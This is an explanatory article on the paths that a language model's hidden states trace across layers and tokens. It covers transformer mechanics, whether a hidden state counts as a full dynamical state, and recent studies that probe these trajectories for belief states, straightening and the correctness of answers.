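# Hidden-state paths in language model text generation

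## How a language model generates text and leaves a path of hidden states

A large language model is a neural network that generates text one token at a time, where a token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. To produce each token, the network computes long lists of numbers called activations. The list for one token after one layer is a hidden state. A list of 768 numbers can serve as the coordinates of a point in a 768-dimensional space, so researchers can treat each hidden state as a point, connect the points in token order, and study the resulting path. They hope to find information that the text does not show, such as early signs of a mistake. Nearly all of this work uses open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters, because a company's chat interface gives users only the text.

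### One step of generation

Most language models are decoder-only transformers, networks that process text from left to right and predict what comes next. *On the Multi-Index, Multi-Rate, and Multi-Phase Dynamics of Decoder-Only Language Models* (Pakniyat, 2026) gives the formulas for a full step and the sizes for GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019. GPT-2 small is tiny by today's standards, but newer transformers follow the same plan and differ in details.

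The step begins with the context, meaning the prompt and whatever text the model has generated so far. A tokenizer cuts it into tokens from a fixed vocabulary, which has 50,257 entries in GPT-2 small. The model can attend to at most 1,024 tokens, and once a text outgrows that limit the oldest tokens drop out. Each token in the vocabulary has its own learned vector of 768 numbers, its embedding. The model looks this up and adds a second vector that encodes the token's position, so that token $i$ starts out as

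$$h_i^{(0)} = \text{embedding of token } i + \text{embedding of position } i.$$

At this stage the vector contains no information about the neighbouring words, so "bank" has the same embedding in a text about rivers as in one about loans.

The vector then passes through a stack of layers, 12 of them in GPT-2 small. Each layer makes two additions to it:

$$\tilde h_i = h_i^{(\ell-1)} + \text{attention update}, \qquad h_i^{(\ell)} = \tilde h_i + \text{MLP update}.$$

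The first update brings in information from other tokens. For every token, the layer computes a query, a key and a value, which are three shorter vectors. It compares the query of token $i$ with the key of each token $j$ up to and including $i$, and converts the results into weights that add up to one:

$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{64})}{\sum_{p \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_p/\sqrt{64})}, \qquad j \le i.$$

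The model averages the values using these weights and computes the update from the result. GPT-2 small does this 12 times in parallel in each layer, with vectors of 64 numbers, then joins the 12 results and maps them to a single vector of 768 numbers. Tokens after the one being updated get a weight of exactly zero. The hidden state for "bank" can therefore use information from "river" in "the river bank" but not in "the bank of the river", where only the hidden states of later tokens can draw on both words to represent the meaning.

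The second update comes from a small network called a multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, which works on each token separately. It expands the token's vector to 3,072 numbers, applies a nonlinear function and shrinks the result back to 768.

Before each of the two updates, the layer normalises its input, which matters when measuring distances between hidden states. It subtracts the mean of the 768 numbers, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift. Pakniyat shows that this amounts to projecting the vector onto a sphere. Doubling a hidden state's length leaves the normalised version unchanged, apart from the effect of a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Two hidden states can therefore be far apart and still have almost identical normalised versions in the next layer. Length still matters, though, because an update of a given size changes the direction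 of a long vector less than that of a short one.

After the last layer, the model normalises the vector of the final token once more and multiplies it by a matrix that yields one score for every entry in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits. The softmax function converts them into probabilities,

$$p_j = \frac{\exp(z_j/\tau)}{\sum_k \exp(z_k/\tau)},$$

where $z_j$ is the logit of token $j$ and $\tau$ is the temperature, a setting that the user or the developer chooses. Suppose that there were only three tokens, with logits 2, 1 and 0. At temperature 1 their probabilities are about 67%, 24% and 9%. At temperature 0.5 the first token's share rises to 87%, and at temperature 2 it falls to 51%. As the temperature approaches zero the top token wins every time, a rule known as greedy decoding.

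A sampling program then draws one token at random according to these probabilities and appends it to the context. The whole step repeats with the longer text.

Drawing each token is the only random step. Everything from the embeddings to the logits is a fixed calculation, so a researcher who has the weights can feed a finished text back through the model and recover its hidden states, up to rounding. The path therefore adds no information to the text and the weights, but it can present that information in a more convenient form, including traces of what the model nearly wrote. For example, if two continuations had probabilities of 51% and 49%, the text records only the one drawn, while the hidden state before the draw gives both probabilities.

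In practice, the model stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens in a key-value cache and reads them when it processes a new token, instead of recomputing the whole context at every step. Pakniyat proves that this gives exactly the same logits as recomputing everything, because a new token cannot change the hidden states of the tokens before it. Earlier points on the path therefore stay fixed, and the path grows only at its end. The cache is also much larger than any single point on the path. In GPT-2 small, it holds 18,432 numbers for every token in the context (a key and a value of 768 numbers each, in each of 12 layers).

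### Two paths through the same grid

A text of three tokens, run through a model with three layers, leaves nine hidden states:

| | Token 1: "The" | Token 2: "cat" | Token 3: "sat" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| After layer 1 | $h_1^{(1)}$ | $h_2^{(1)}$ | $h_3^{(1)}$ |
| After layer 2 | $h_1^{(2)}$ | $h_2^{(2)}$ | $h_3^{(2)}$ |
| After layer 3 | $h_1^{(3)}$ | $h_2^{(3)}$ | $h_3^{(3)}$ |

Each row is a token-axis path, which follows the hidden states at one layer from one token to the next. Each column is a layer-axis path, which follows a single token through the layers during one forward pass, a run of the network from embedding to logits.

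Down a column, each hidden state is the one above it plus the layer's two updates. Neighbours in a row have no such direct link. The model computes $h_3^{(2)}$ from the whole row above, $h_1^{(1)}$, $h_2^{(1)}$ and $h_3^{(1)}$, without using its left-hand neighbour $h_2^{(2)}$. Neighbours in a row may still resemble each other because they draw on nearly the same context, but the formula doesn't guarantee this, so the resemblance has to be measured.

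Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, describes layers and tokens as two clocks that run at different speeds, with a full pass through the layers in each tick of the token clock. Training is a third clock, which is stopped while the model writes. The layer clock runs for between 6 and about 100 ticks, and its rule changes at each tick because every layer has its own weights. The token clock can run for thousands of ticks in a long answer. The weights stay the same from one token tick to the next, but the context the model reads keeps growing. Pakniyat complains that control theorists routinely treat the two processes as one. The same warning applies to hidden-state studies, where "trajectory" can mean the path through the layers or the path across tokens, and a finding about one does not automatically hold for the other.

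Anyone who measures a token-axis path also has to choose a stride, which is how often to sample it, such as every token, every tenth token or once per sentence. A path that jerks back and forth from word to word may look fairly straight when sampled once per sentence. Many of the studies use chains of thought, the intermediate reasoning that a model writes out before its answer. These are long, and on a mathematics problem the researcher can check whether the answer is right.

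### Probes and the scores that come with them

To find out whether hidden states contain some piece of information, researchers usually train a probe, a small classifier or regression that predicts a property of the text from the hidden state. The property might be whether a half-finished solution will end in a wrong answer. If the probe does well on texts outside its training set, the hidden states contain the information in a form that is easy to extract, but this does not show that the model uses it.

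A common measure of such predictions, when the outcome is yes or no, is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the chance that the probe gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen solution that ended wrong than to a randomly chosen one that ended right, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. AUROC doesn't measure how common errors are, so a detector with an AUROC of 0.9 can still raise mostly false alarms if only one answer in a hundred is wrong.

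R squared applies to predictions of a quantity, such as a coordinate of the next hidden state. It is the share of the variance that the prediction accounts for,

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum (y - \hat y)^2}{\sum (y - \bar y)^2},$$

where $y$ is the true value, $\hat y$ the prediction and $\bar y$ the average. A score of 1 means no error at all. A prediction that always names the average gets 0, and on new data a bad model can fall below that.

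### What counts as a state

Much of the vocabulary of this research comes from the mathematics of moving systems, where "state" has a stricter meaning than in "hidden state". There, a state must include everything needed to determine the system's future. A pendulum's position is not enough, because when the rod hangs straight down, the pendulum may be swinging left, swinging right or hanging still. Its position and velocity together are enough. For a frictionless pendulum of length $L$ with angle $\theta$, they determine all later motion through the equation $\ddot\theta = -(g/L)\sin\theta$, where $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity.

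The pendulum's angle and velocity together make up its phase space, where each point determines the system's whole future. Two different paths in this space can never cross, because the crossing point would have two futures. If we plot only the angle, the pendulum passes through the same points repeatedly, and it can be moving in either direction when it does.

Farid compares a language model to a forced pendulum, which an outside force keeps pushing. Forecasting the pendulum's motion requires knowing that force as well as the angle and velocity. Text generation also involves chance, so a state can determine at most the probabilities of the next token. For a model with given weights and temperature, the whole context determines those probabilities. Whether one hidden state at one layer also does so, or lacks necessary information like the angle without the velocity, is a theoretical question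 that affects how every path should be interpreted.

### Where the idea came from

For layers, the idea goes back at least to 2017. Farid recounts that several mathematicians that year treated the layers of residual networks (networks that add updates, as transformers do) as time steps of a differential equation. For generated text, one early source was a discussion on AI alignment forums in 2022 and 2023. It started from the pseudonymous writer janus's account of language models as simulators, and Jan Hendrik Kirchner and others developed it under the name "semiotic physics", the physics of signs. They called a single token the state and the text the trajectory. *A note on semiotic physics*, by a participant called metasemi, explains the trajectory as the prompt plus the output so far after each generation step. Several participants, including metasemi, thought the state should be the whole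 sequence, but Kirchner replied that the mathematics was cleaner with single tokens. The proposal also mapped texts to points in a space of meanings, with off-the-shelf sentence embeddings as a stand-in. One commenter welcomed that step because the dynamics ought to be simpler in the right semantic space than among tokens, but doubted that the approach as a whole would give deep insight. The commenter argued that physicists often have a simple rule and want to know what complicated patterns it produces, whereas in a language model the rule itself is the complicated part. Hidden-state studies in effect use the model's own activations in place of that semantic space.

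That makes the commenter's hunch testable. Researchers can check whether the next hidden state is easier to predict than the next word. They can also test whether sound and failed chains of thought leave paths of different shapes, or whether random vectors with similar statistics would bend in much the same way. If a path does veer off before a wrong answer, they can measure how early this happens and whether pushing the path back changes what the model writes.

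## Theory: whether a hidden state is the full state of the system

While a model generates text without interruption, its context is a full state. Let $s_n = (y_1, \dots, y_n)$ be a context of $n$ tokens and $z(s_n)$ the logits that the model computes from it. In Farid's notation, one step of generation is

$$y_{n+1} \sim \mathrm{softmax}\big(z(s_n)/\tau\big), \qquad s_{n+1} = (s_n, y_{n+1}),$$

where $\sim$ means "drawn at random from". Each new context depends only on the last one and the draw, so the context fixes the probabilities of whole continuations as well as of the next token. A process whose future depends only on its present state in this way is a Markov chain. So metasemi was right, in the forum debate, to want the whole sequence as the state, though a state that gets longer at every step is awkward to do mathematics with.

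The key-value cache works equally well. If $X_n$ is the cache for the first $n$ tokens and $w$ is the next token, Pakniyat shows that two fixed functions are enough to continue:

$$X_{n+1} = \varphi(X_n, w), \qquad z = \eta(X_n, w).$$

The function $\varphi$ adds the keys and values of $w$ to the cache, and $\eta$ returns the logits that follow $w$, both without using the earlier text.

In a conversation, the context doesn't determine what the user will type next or what a search engine or another tool will return when the model calls it. In these cases, the context is the full state of the model, but not of the larger system that includes the user and the tools.

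Because the context gains a token at every step, it never returns to an earlier value. Farid concludes that "loops" and "attractors" in generated text can only refer to the most recent tokens. If a model writes the same sentence a hundred times, the last twenty tokens recur but the full context does not. Pakniyat notes that once a text is longer than the context window and the oldest tokens start to drop out, only finitely many contexts are possible, so a context can recur exactly. Under greedy decoding, one must eventually recur, and the text then repeats forever. But GPT-2 small has about $10^{4814}$ possible contexts of full length, so this argument can't explain loops that appear within a few hundred tokens.

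### What one hidden state leaves out

The last layer's hidden state for the newest token is enough to compute the next token's probabilities, but the model needs the much larger cache to take another step. A middle layer's hidden state is not enough to compute even those probabilities, because the later layers still have to read the cache.

A single hidden state is a partial observation of the system, like the angle of a pendulum without its velocity. Ohkubo (2026), in *Delay-coordinate reconstruction and conditional-moment causal diagnostics in stochastic systems*, notes that partial observation generally destroys the Markov property. The next observed value can then depend on earlier observed values as well as the current one.

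Under certain conditions, the newest hidden state nevertheless identifies the entire context. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that in a decoder-only transformer, two different prompts almost surely produce different last-token hidden states. A function is injective if it never sends two inputs to the same output. The theorem requires a finite vocabulary and context length, real-analytic components (a type of smooth function), and random initial weights from a continuous distribution. It still holds after any finite number of gradient descent steps with step sizes between 0 and 1.

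The proof takes two different prompts and treats the squared distance between their hidden states as a function of the model's weights. This function is real-analytic, so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume. Nikolaou and colleagues rule out the first case by constructing one set of weights that gives the two prompts different hidden states. Random initial weights therefore have zero probability of giving the two prompts the same hidden state, and gradient descent cannot move a region of weights that has volume into one that has none. Exceptions have to be built deliberately, for instance by giving two tokens exactly the same embedding.

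The team's experiments agreed with the theory. They made about 5 billion comparisons among 100,000 prompts and found no two with the same hidden state in any layer of any model tested. Two states counted as a collision if they were within 0.000001 of each other, and the closest pair in the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model from Meta, was 0.62 apart.

This result is weaker than it may seem, because a vector can determine the context without similar vectors having similar futures. A single real number can also identify a whole text. If each of GPT-2's 50,257 tokens gets a five-digit code, starting from 00001, and a text's codes are written in order after a decimal point, every text has its own number. Two 1,000-token texts that differ only in the last word have numbers that agree to more than 4,990 decimal places, even if one ends in "guilty" and the other in "innocent".

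Updating the digit code is easy, because it only means adding five digits to the code, but predicting the next token means decoding the text and running a language model on it. With a last-layer hidden state, prediction is easy and updating is hard. Computing the next token's probabilities takes one normalisation and one matrix multiplication. The next hidden state can in principle be computed by recovering the context, appending the new token and running the whole model again, but this rule is no simpler than the model, and the theorem doesn't give a simpler one.

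Even recovering the prompt is difficult. Nikolaou and colleagues' algorithm, SIPIT, tries candidate tokens for the first position until one reproduces the recorded hidden state, then repeats this for each later position. It recovered 20-token prompts from GPT-2 small without error, in 28 seconds on average, but it needs the hidden states at every position. They leave efficient recovery from the last position's hidden state alone to future work. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) likewise distinguishes whether an inverse exists in theory from whether anyone can find it in practice.

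Finite precision also prevents a hidden state from perfectly recording every long text. If a computer stores each of GPT-2 small's 768 numbers in 16 bits, a hidden state can take at most $2^{12288}$ values, or about $10^{3699}$. That is far fewer than the $10^{4814}$ full-length contexts, so some contexts must share a hidden state. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which concerns exact real numbers. In practice, such collisions seem to be extremely rare.

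### Belief states

A useful state only has to keep the information from the past that matters for the future, in a form that is easy to use. Statisticians call a summary of the past sufficient if it gives the same probabilities for every possible future as the full past does.

A small example shows what such a summary looks like. Suppose that a source is in one of two hidden states, A or B. At each step it emits a 1 with probability 0.8 if it is in A and 0.2 if it is in B, and otherwise a 0. It then stays in its state with probability 0.9 or switches with probability 0.1. This is a hidden Markov model, in which an observer sees the symbols but not the states. Let $b$ be the probability, given the symbols so far, that the source is now in A. After a 1, the new value is

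$$b' = 0.1 + 0.8 \times \frac{0.8\,b}{0.8\,b + 0.2\,(1-b)}.$$

The fraction is Bayes' rule, and the rest of the formula accounts for a possible switch. After a 0, the numbers 0.8 and 0.2 in the fraction swap places. If $b$ starts at 0.5, a 1 makes the fraction 0.8, so $b$ rises to 0.74.

| Symbols seen | Probability of A | Probability that the next symbol is 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| none | 0.50 | 0.50 |
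| 1 | 0.74 | 0.644 |
| 0 | 0.26 | 0.356 |
| 1, 1 | 0.835 | 0.701 |
| 1, 0 | 0.433 | 0.460 |
| 0, 1 | 0.567 | 0.540 |

This probability is the observer's belief state. It remains a single number however many symbols arrive, and the observer can discard the symbols after each update. Recent symbols count for more than old ones, so "1, 0" and "0, 1" lead to different beliefs. Even an endless run of 1s cannot raise the belief above about 0.87, because the source may have just switched.

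The sequence of beliefs is a path in which each new symbol determines the next step. From 0.74, the belief moves to 0.835 if the next symbol is 1 and to 0.433 if it is 0. Before seeing the symbol, an observer can minimise the expected squared error by forecasting the probability-weighted average of these two values, 0.692, but the belief cannot move to that value. The same kind of problem arises when predicting a language model's next hidden state without knowing the next token, and researchers have used entropy to compare the uncertainty about the next state with the uncertainty about the next token.

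In this example the belief and the next symbol's probability determine each other, but often they don't. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) describes a source that endlessly repeats a 0, a 1 and a random bit. An observer who has just started watching gives the next bit a 50% chance of being 1. An observer who has seen "01" gives the same probability, because the random bit is due, but also knows that a 0 will follow it. A model that kept only the next bit's probabilities would lose that information.

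Shai and colleagues trained small transformers on symbols from known hidden Markov models and looked for the belief states in the activations. One source, Mess3, has three hidden states, and its possible belief states form a fractal inside a triangle. A linear regression from the last layer's 64-dimensional activations to the belief states recovered the fractal. When the team shuffled which activations were paired with which belief states, the regression placed every point near the triangle's centre, so the fractal was not an artifact of the regression.

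Their other source repeatedly emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 if the first two differ. An observer of this source can be in 36 different belief states, many of which give the same probabilities for the next bit. The team found the belief state in linear form only when they joined the hidden states of all the trained transformer's layers into one vector, and not in any single layer. A token-axis path at one layer of that model therefore misses part of what a linear probe can find in all layers together.

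These sources have three to five hidden states and emit two or three symbols. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested six full-sized open-weight models that nobody had trained on such sources. They gave the models prompts of 20,000 letters from 40 hidden Markov models and trained linear probes to predict the belief from the models' hidden states. At the best layer, the probes reached an R squared between 0.83 and 0.99. For two of the four families of sources, the beliefs were easier to read from the models' hidden states than from the correct next-letter probabilities, so the models were doing more than predicting the next letter.

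Part of the high scores has a simpler explanation, since for three of the four main sources, probes also scored surprisingly well on control sequences in which each letter depended at most on the previous one. The team also chose sources that the models could predict well. When the team changed the hidden states to match a different belief, the models' predictions changed accordingly. But this also altered the part of the belief that determines the next letter's probabilities, which could explain the effect.

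Ordinary language has far more hidden structure than any of these sources. Shai and colleagues expect its belief states to need more dimensions than a hidden state has, so a model could at best hold them in compressed form. They do not know what information the compression would keep.

### Training hidden states to be sufficient

Attention lets a transformer look up any earlier token when it needs to, so next-token training puts little pressure on it to pack the past into the newest hidden state. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, add that pressure. Next to the transformer they train a small network $g$, which receives the current last-layer hidden state and the next token and has to predict the next hidden state, $\hat h_{t+1} = g(h_t, y_{t+1})$. With a prediction one step ahead, the training loss at each position is

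$$-\log p(y_{t+1} \mid h_t) \;+\; \lambda_1\, D\big(h_{t+1}, \hat h_{t+1}\big) \;+\; \lambda_2\, \mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot \mid h_{t+1}) \,\|\, p(\cdot \mid \hat h_{t+1})\big).$$

The first term is the ordinary next-token training loss. In the second, $D$ measures the distance between the real hidden state and the predicted one. The third compares the token probabilities that the two states would produce, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. The weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set how much the extra terms count. Training treats the real hidden state as a fixed target, which keeps the model from reducing the extra terms simply by making all its hidden states alike.

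If both the token probabilities and the predicted hidden states are exactly right, the hidden state is sufficient. From $h_t$ one can compute the next token's probabilities, draw a token, use $g$ to get the next hidden state, and repeat until the text ends, without referring to the context.

Under the formal definition of sufficiency, the injectivity theorem implies that almost every hidden state is sufficient, because a vector that identifies the context contains all the information in it. Teoh and colleagues write that next-token training alone doesn't guarantee sufficiency. The two claims are compatible if the counterexamples are among the theorem's zero-volume exceptions. The formal definition doesn't account for how hard the information is to extract, whereas the new loss requires an update rule simple enough for a small network to learn.

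The method was tested on transformers trained on taxi routes through Manhattan, where the true state is the taxi's intersection. The ordinary model and the model trained with the new method both gave legal next turns 100% of the time. But when two routes led to the same intersection and had the same destination, the ordinary model continued them identically in 65% of cases, and the new one in 71%. The new model's hidden states varied in about 53 directions, compared with 160 for the ordinary model. With random detours, 95% of the new model's routes were valid, compared with 85% of the ordinary model's. The new training helps, but the 71% result shows that the model's hidden state is still far from a true state.

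For ordinary text, the gains in accuracy were small. Among models with 1.3 billion parameters, average accuracy on standard tests rose from 58.8% to 59.2%, while next-token prediction became slightly worse. The result more relevant to hidden-state paths is that $g$ could draft several tokens at a time without the full model. On Wikipedia text, the full model accepted an average of 4.6 drafted tokens before it had to correct one. A simple rule can therefore predict a language model's hidden states a few tokens ahead, at least in a model trained for this purpose.

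### Windows of past states

If one observation is not enough, several in a row may be. Two photographs of a pendulum taken a moment apart show its angle and which way it is swinging. Using a window of past observations as the state is called delay embedding, and the mathematician Floris Takens proved in 1981 when it works. For a system with state $x$, a measurement $h$ and a rule $\phi_\tau$ that moves the system forward by a time $\tau$, the window is

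$$\big(h(x),\; h(\phi_\tau(x)),\; \dots,\; h(\phi_{(m-1)\tau}(x))\big).$$

Takens' theorem says that if the states form a $d$-dimensional space and $m$ is at least $2d+1$, then for almost any smooth measurement, each window of $m$ successive measurements corresponds to exactly one state. *Measure-Theoretic Time-Delay Embedding* (Botvinick-Greenhouse, Oprea and colleagues, 2024) sets out the theorem's further conditions, and text generation meets few of them.

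| Takens' theorem requires | In text generation |
| --- | --- |
| a deterministic rule | sampling adds chance at every token |
| a smooth, bounded space of fixed dimension $d$ | the context is a list of separate symbols that keeps growing, with no known $d$ |
| smooth motion | the hidden state jumps from one token to the next |
| measurements without noise | hidden states are exact up to rounding |

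Greedy decoding removes the randomness, but the list of symbols still grows. Some versions of the theorem allow random inputs. *Phase space embedding of electrocardiograms*, by Richter and Schreiber, explains one by the mathematician Jaroslav Stark and colleagues, in which a window can recover the state if the sequence of random inputs is known. That sequence is usually unknown for a heartbeat, but for a language model it consists of the sampled tokens, which the text records. However, the prompt and all the sampled tokens together make up the context, which is already the full state, so there is nothing left to reconstruct.

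When the random inputs are still to come, a window can at best give the probabilities of different futures. Ohkubo argues, without a rigorous proof, that delay embedding in random systems should aim to recover from a window the averages and other moments of the future distribution. In the two-state example, these are the average of 0.692 and the spread around it.

The same example shows why short windows can work quite well. Two 1s in a row put the belief between 0.68 and 0.87, whatever came before them, and three put it between 0.82 and 0.87, so older symbols soon have little effect on the belief. Older text may matter for longer in a detective story, where the last chapter can depend on a detail from the first.

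*Narrative as a Dynamical System* (2023) nonetheless applied delay embedding to the paragraphs of *War and Peace* and, for comparison, to the same paragraphs in random order. *Delay Embedding Theory of Neural Sequence Models* (Ostrow, Eisen and Fiete, 2024) found that one-layer transformers trained on noisy, partly observed time series learn usable delay embeddings, though less efficiently than state-space models, another kind of sequence network.

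Du and Tanaka-Ishii (2025), in *Correlation Dimension of Auto-Regressive Large Language Models*, joined several successive vectors of next-token log-probabilities into one and estimated how many dimensions the resulting path fills. The estimate was nearly the same as for single vectors, and they infer that a single vector already contains much of the long-range structure. This result doesn't show that a single vector is a full state, because two descriptions of a text can fill the same number of dimensions and still differ in what they predict. A window of several successive states may still be useful in practice, and experiments that transplant hidden states suggest that a window tracks meaning better than a single state does.

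Even a successful delay embedding would be a poor guide to a path's shape. *A First Analysis of the Stability of Takens' Embedding* (2014) points out that the theorem guarantees that the embedding preserves topology, such as whether a path closes into a loop, but not geometry, so distances and bends can change completely.

### Where "phase space" is exact

The set of all contexts and the set of all caches are each a phase space in the exact sense, provided that nobody interrupts the generation and that each point only has to determine the probabilities of its possible futures. The beliefs about the two-state source also form a phase space, with one dimension. The hidden states of an ordinary language model at one layer form a phase space only by analogy.

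The analogy holds in that paths almost never cross exactly, because two contexts almost never share a hidden state. It is weaker when two states are close but not identical. A pendulum started twice from almost the same angle and velocity will move almost identically for a while. Two nearly identical last-layer hidden states give nearly identical probabilities for the next token, but theory does not guarantee any similarity after that, even if both texts continue with the same word. Whether the similarity lasts has to be tested, and the answer may differ between models and layers.

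## Studies along the layers compared with studies along the tokens

Many studies of hidden-state "trajectories" follow a token through the layers and never look at the path from one token to the next. The two paths move by different rules:

$$h_i^{(\ell+1)} = h_i^{(\ell)} + f_\ell\big(h_1^{(\ell)}, \dots, h_i^{(\ell)}\big), \qquad h_{n+1}^{(\ell)} = G_\ell(s_n, y_{n+1}).$$

Here $f_\ell$ is the combined attention and MLP update at layer $\ell$, and it differs from layer to layer. $G_\ell$ runs the model on the context $s_n$ plus the newly sampled token $y_{n+1}$ and returns the hidden state at layer $\ell$. This function is the same at every token. Only the steps along the token axis are random, because each one depends on a newly sampled token.

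Some concepts, such as attractors and length, mean different things for layer paths and token paths. An attractor is a set of states that a system approaches from nearby and then stays in. A layer path has only a few dozen steps, and one layer may change a vector that the previous layer left alone, so it is unclear what "staying" would mean. A token path has time to settle, but sampling one unlikely token can send it elsewhere. All layer paths through a given model have the same number of steps, while token paths grow with the answer. *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* (Gjølbye, Hansen and Koyejo, 2026) shows that longer token paths are less direct for purely mechanical reasons.

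### A stochastic equation without chance

In *Lines of Thought in Large Language Models*, Sarfati, Liu and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt to write an equation for layer paths. They cut Thoreau's *Walden* into thousands of chunks of 50 tokens, ran each through GPT-2 medium, and recorded the last token's hidden state after each of the 24 layers. The paths for chunks with different meanings followed much the same route, with individual variation around it.

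After each layer, the team kept only the directions in which the bundle varied most, to see how many mattered. With 256 of the 1,024 directions kept, the next-token probabilities diverged from the originals only about 10% as much as the probabilities for unrelated inputs diverged from each other. The important directions rotate from layer to layer, so no fixed set of 256 would work for the whole path.

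The team then forecast where a path at layer $t$ would be $\tau$ layers later:

$$x(t+\tau) = R(t+\tau)\,\Lambda(t,\tau)\,R(t)^{\top} x(t) + w(t,\tau).$$

Here $R(t)$ contains the bundle's main directions at layer $t$, $\Lambda$ stretches each direction by as much as the bundle has widened along it, and $w$ is the remainder. Across chunks, $w$ looked like zero-mean Gaussian noise with a variance of $0.64\,e^{0.18(t+\tau)}$ in each coordinate, which grows by about 20% per layer. The same pattern, with different constants, appeared in Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and two small Llama 3.2 models, although the final layer didn't fit in Mistral 7B or the Llama 3.2 models.

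Sarfati and colleagues also wrote this as a Langevin equation, the form physicists use to describe a particle that molecules jostle at random. They stress, however, that the real layer paths are deterministic and that $w$ only represents the error of a linear forecast from one token's position. Because $w$ has nothing to do with sampling, the equation can't be used to estimate how much randomness there is in generated text.

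The variance in the noise formula depends only on the layer of arrival, so a forecast from layer 20 to layer 21 is about as uncertain as one from layer 12 to layer 21. This is odd, because a jostled particle becomes harder to locate the longer it drifts. The team reports close agreement between the cloud of forecast positions and the cloud of real ones, which is an easier test than forecasting each path.

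Training shapes these paths. In a GPT-2 with random weights, they were almost straight and parallel, and the noise formula failed. When the team randomised only layers 13 to 24, the paths stopped at layer 12 and spread out a little around that point. In the trained model, however, strings of random tokens followed paths close to those of real text, though a linear classifier could separate the two at every layer.

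### Continuity and recovery across layers

Fernando and Guitchounts (2025), in *Transformer Dynamics*, borrowed their methods from neuroscience. They ran 1,000 short Wikipedia passages through Llama 3.1 8B and recorded the last token's hidden state twice per layer, before the attention update and before the MLP update, giving 64 points per path. For each of the 4,096 coordinates, they measured the correlation between its values at successive points. The correlations were typically above 0.8 even in the earliest layers and rose with depth.

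They call this continuity unexpected, but the architecture accounts for much of it. Each point is the previous one plus an update. Suppose that the update is unrelated to the current value and has three quarters of its standard deviation. The correlation between old and new values is then

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + 0.75^2}} = 0.8.$$

Even a large, unrelated change therefore leaves a correlation of 0.8. Successive hidden states along the token axis are not linked by such a sum, so the result is no reason to expect them to change smoothly.

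The pair also plotted each coordinate's value against its rate of change across layers. The average coordinate circled about 10.7 times, compared with roughly zero when they shuffled the layers. They compare this circling to unstable periodic orbits. Some circling is expected in this kind of plot because the value rises whenever the rate of change is positive and falls whenever it is negative, so any smooth signal that goes up and down circles in the same direction. A periodic orbit in the strict sense also needs a rule that stays the same from one round to the next, which the layers don't provide.

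In their most interesting test, they replaced the hidden state at a chosen layer and checked whether the path returned to its usual course. They took the replacements from a grid of points on the plane spanned by the two directions in which the paths varied most. The path returned fairly well after replacements at layers 7, 15 and 23. After replacements at layer 0 it often ended far away, and the effect at layer 31 was even more drastic.

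Fernando and Guitchounts summarise this as attractor-like behaviour in the lower layers, but the recovery they describe is strongest in the middle of the network. The failure at layer 31 is also hard to interpret, because that is the last layer and the path has almost no steps left to recover. The experiment used a single prompt, the line "I'm sorry, Dave. I'm afraid I can't do that." It gives some evidence that middle layers can correct a disturbance within one forward pass, but it does not show whether a disturbed model returns to its earlier course over the next hundred tokens.

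### Shape statistics and full vectors

Damirchi, Meza De la Jara and colleagues (2026), in *Truth as a Trajectory*, asked whether layer paths differ between right and wrong answers. They gave models questions with ready-made candidate answers, so the models generated no text. They first tried single-number summaries of the path, such as its speed, acceleration, curvature and total length. Speed was best at separating right from wrong answers on Llama 3.1 8B, but no summary worked consistently across datasets, and the results on Qwen2.5-14B were even less consistent.

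They then trained a small recurrent network as a classifier on the full displacement vectors, which are the changes each layer makes to each token's hidden state. The network reads all the layers for the first token, then all the layers for the second, and so on. Its input combines both axes, and the team could remove one at a time. The classifier was trained on either the harder or the easier half of ARC, a science exam benchmark, and the table gives its average accuracy on eight question sets it had not trained on.

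| What the classifier receives | Trained on ARC-Challenge | Trained on ARC-Easy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hidden state at the middle layer (linear probe) | 70.5% | 71.0% |
| Displacements at the middle layer, all tokens | 70.4% | 70.8% |
| Displacements of the final token, all layers | 73.7% | 76.1% |
| All displacements, order ignored | 73.2% | 72.8% |
| All displacements, in order | 79.3% | 76.3% |
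| All hidden states, in order | 83.6% | 76.6% |

Full vectors clearly carried more usable information than the summaries. Following one token across the layers beat a simple probe, but following one layer across the tokens did not. This applies to judging a supplied answer. Long chains of thought that a model writes itself could behave differently, and Damirchi and colleagues leave those to future work. A later detector, in *Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory* (2026), also works on supplied answers.

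The bottom row of the table gives only mixed support to the team's argument that displacements strip away the content of particular words and leave the process of reasoning. Plain hidden states did slightly better after training on ARC-Easy and clearly better after ARC-Challenge. Displacements did better, by 76.8% to 69.9%, when the training set was OpenBookQA, another set of science questions. The two inputs contain almost the same information, since adding up a token's displacements recovers its hidden state except for the initial embedding. The choice between them may mostly depend on which form a small network learns from more easily.

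### Straightening: a token-axis result that spans the layers

Vision researchers have proposed that the brain turns the jumble of successive video frames into a straighter path, which is easier to extrapolate. Hosseini and Fedorenko (2023), in *Large language models implicitly learn to straighten neural sentence trajectories*, tested the same idea on language models. At a fixed layer, they took the step from each token's hidden state to the next, $v_k = h_{k+1} - h_k$, and measured the angle between successive steps:

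$$c_k = \arccos\left(\frac{v_{k+1}\cdot v_k}{\|v_{k+1}\|\,\|v_k\|}\right).$$

They averaged the angles over each of 8,408 human-written sentences at each of GPT-2 XL's 48 layers. The average angle fell by about ten degrees from the first layer to the middle ones, then rose again for some sentences. It did not fall in an untrained copy of the model. Larger models straightened the paths more, and so did models trained on more text, up to about 100 million words.

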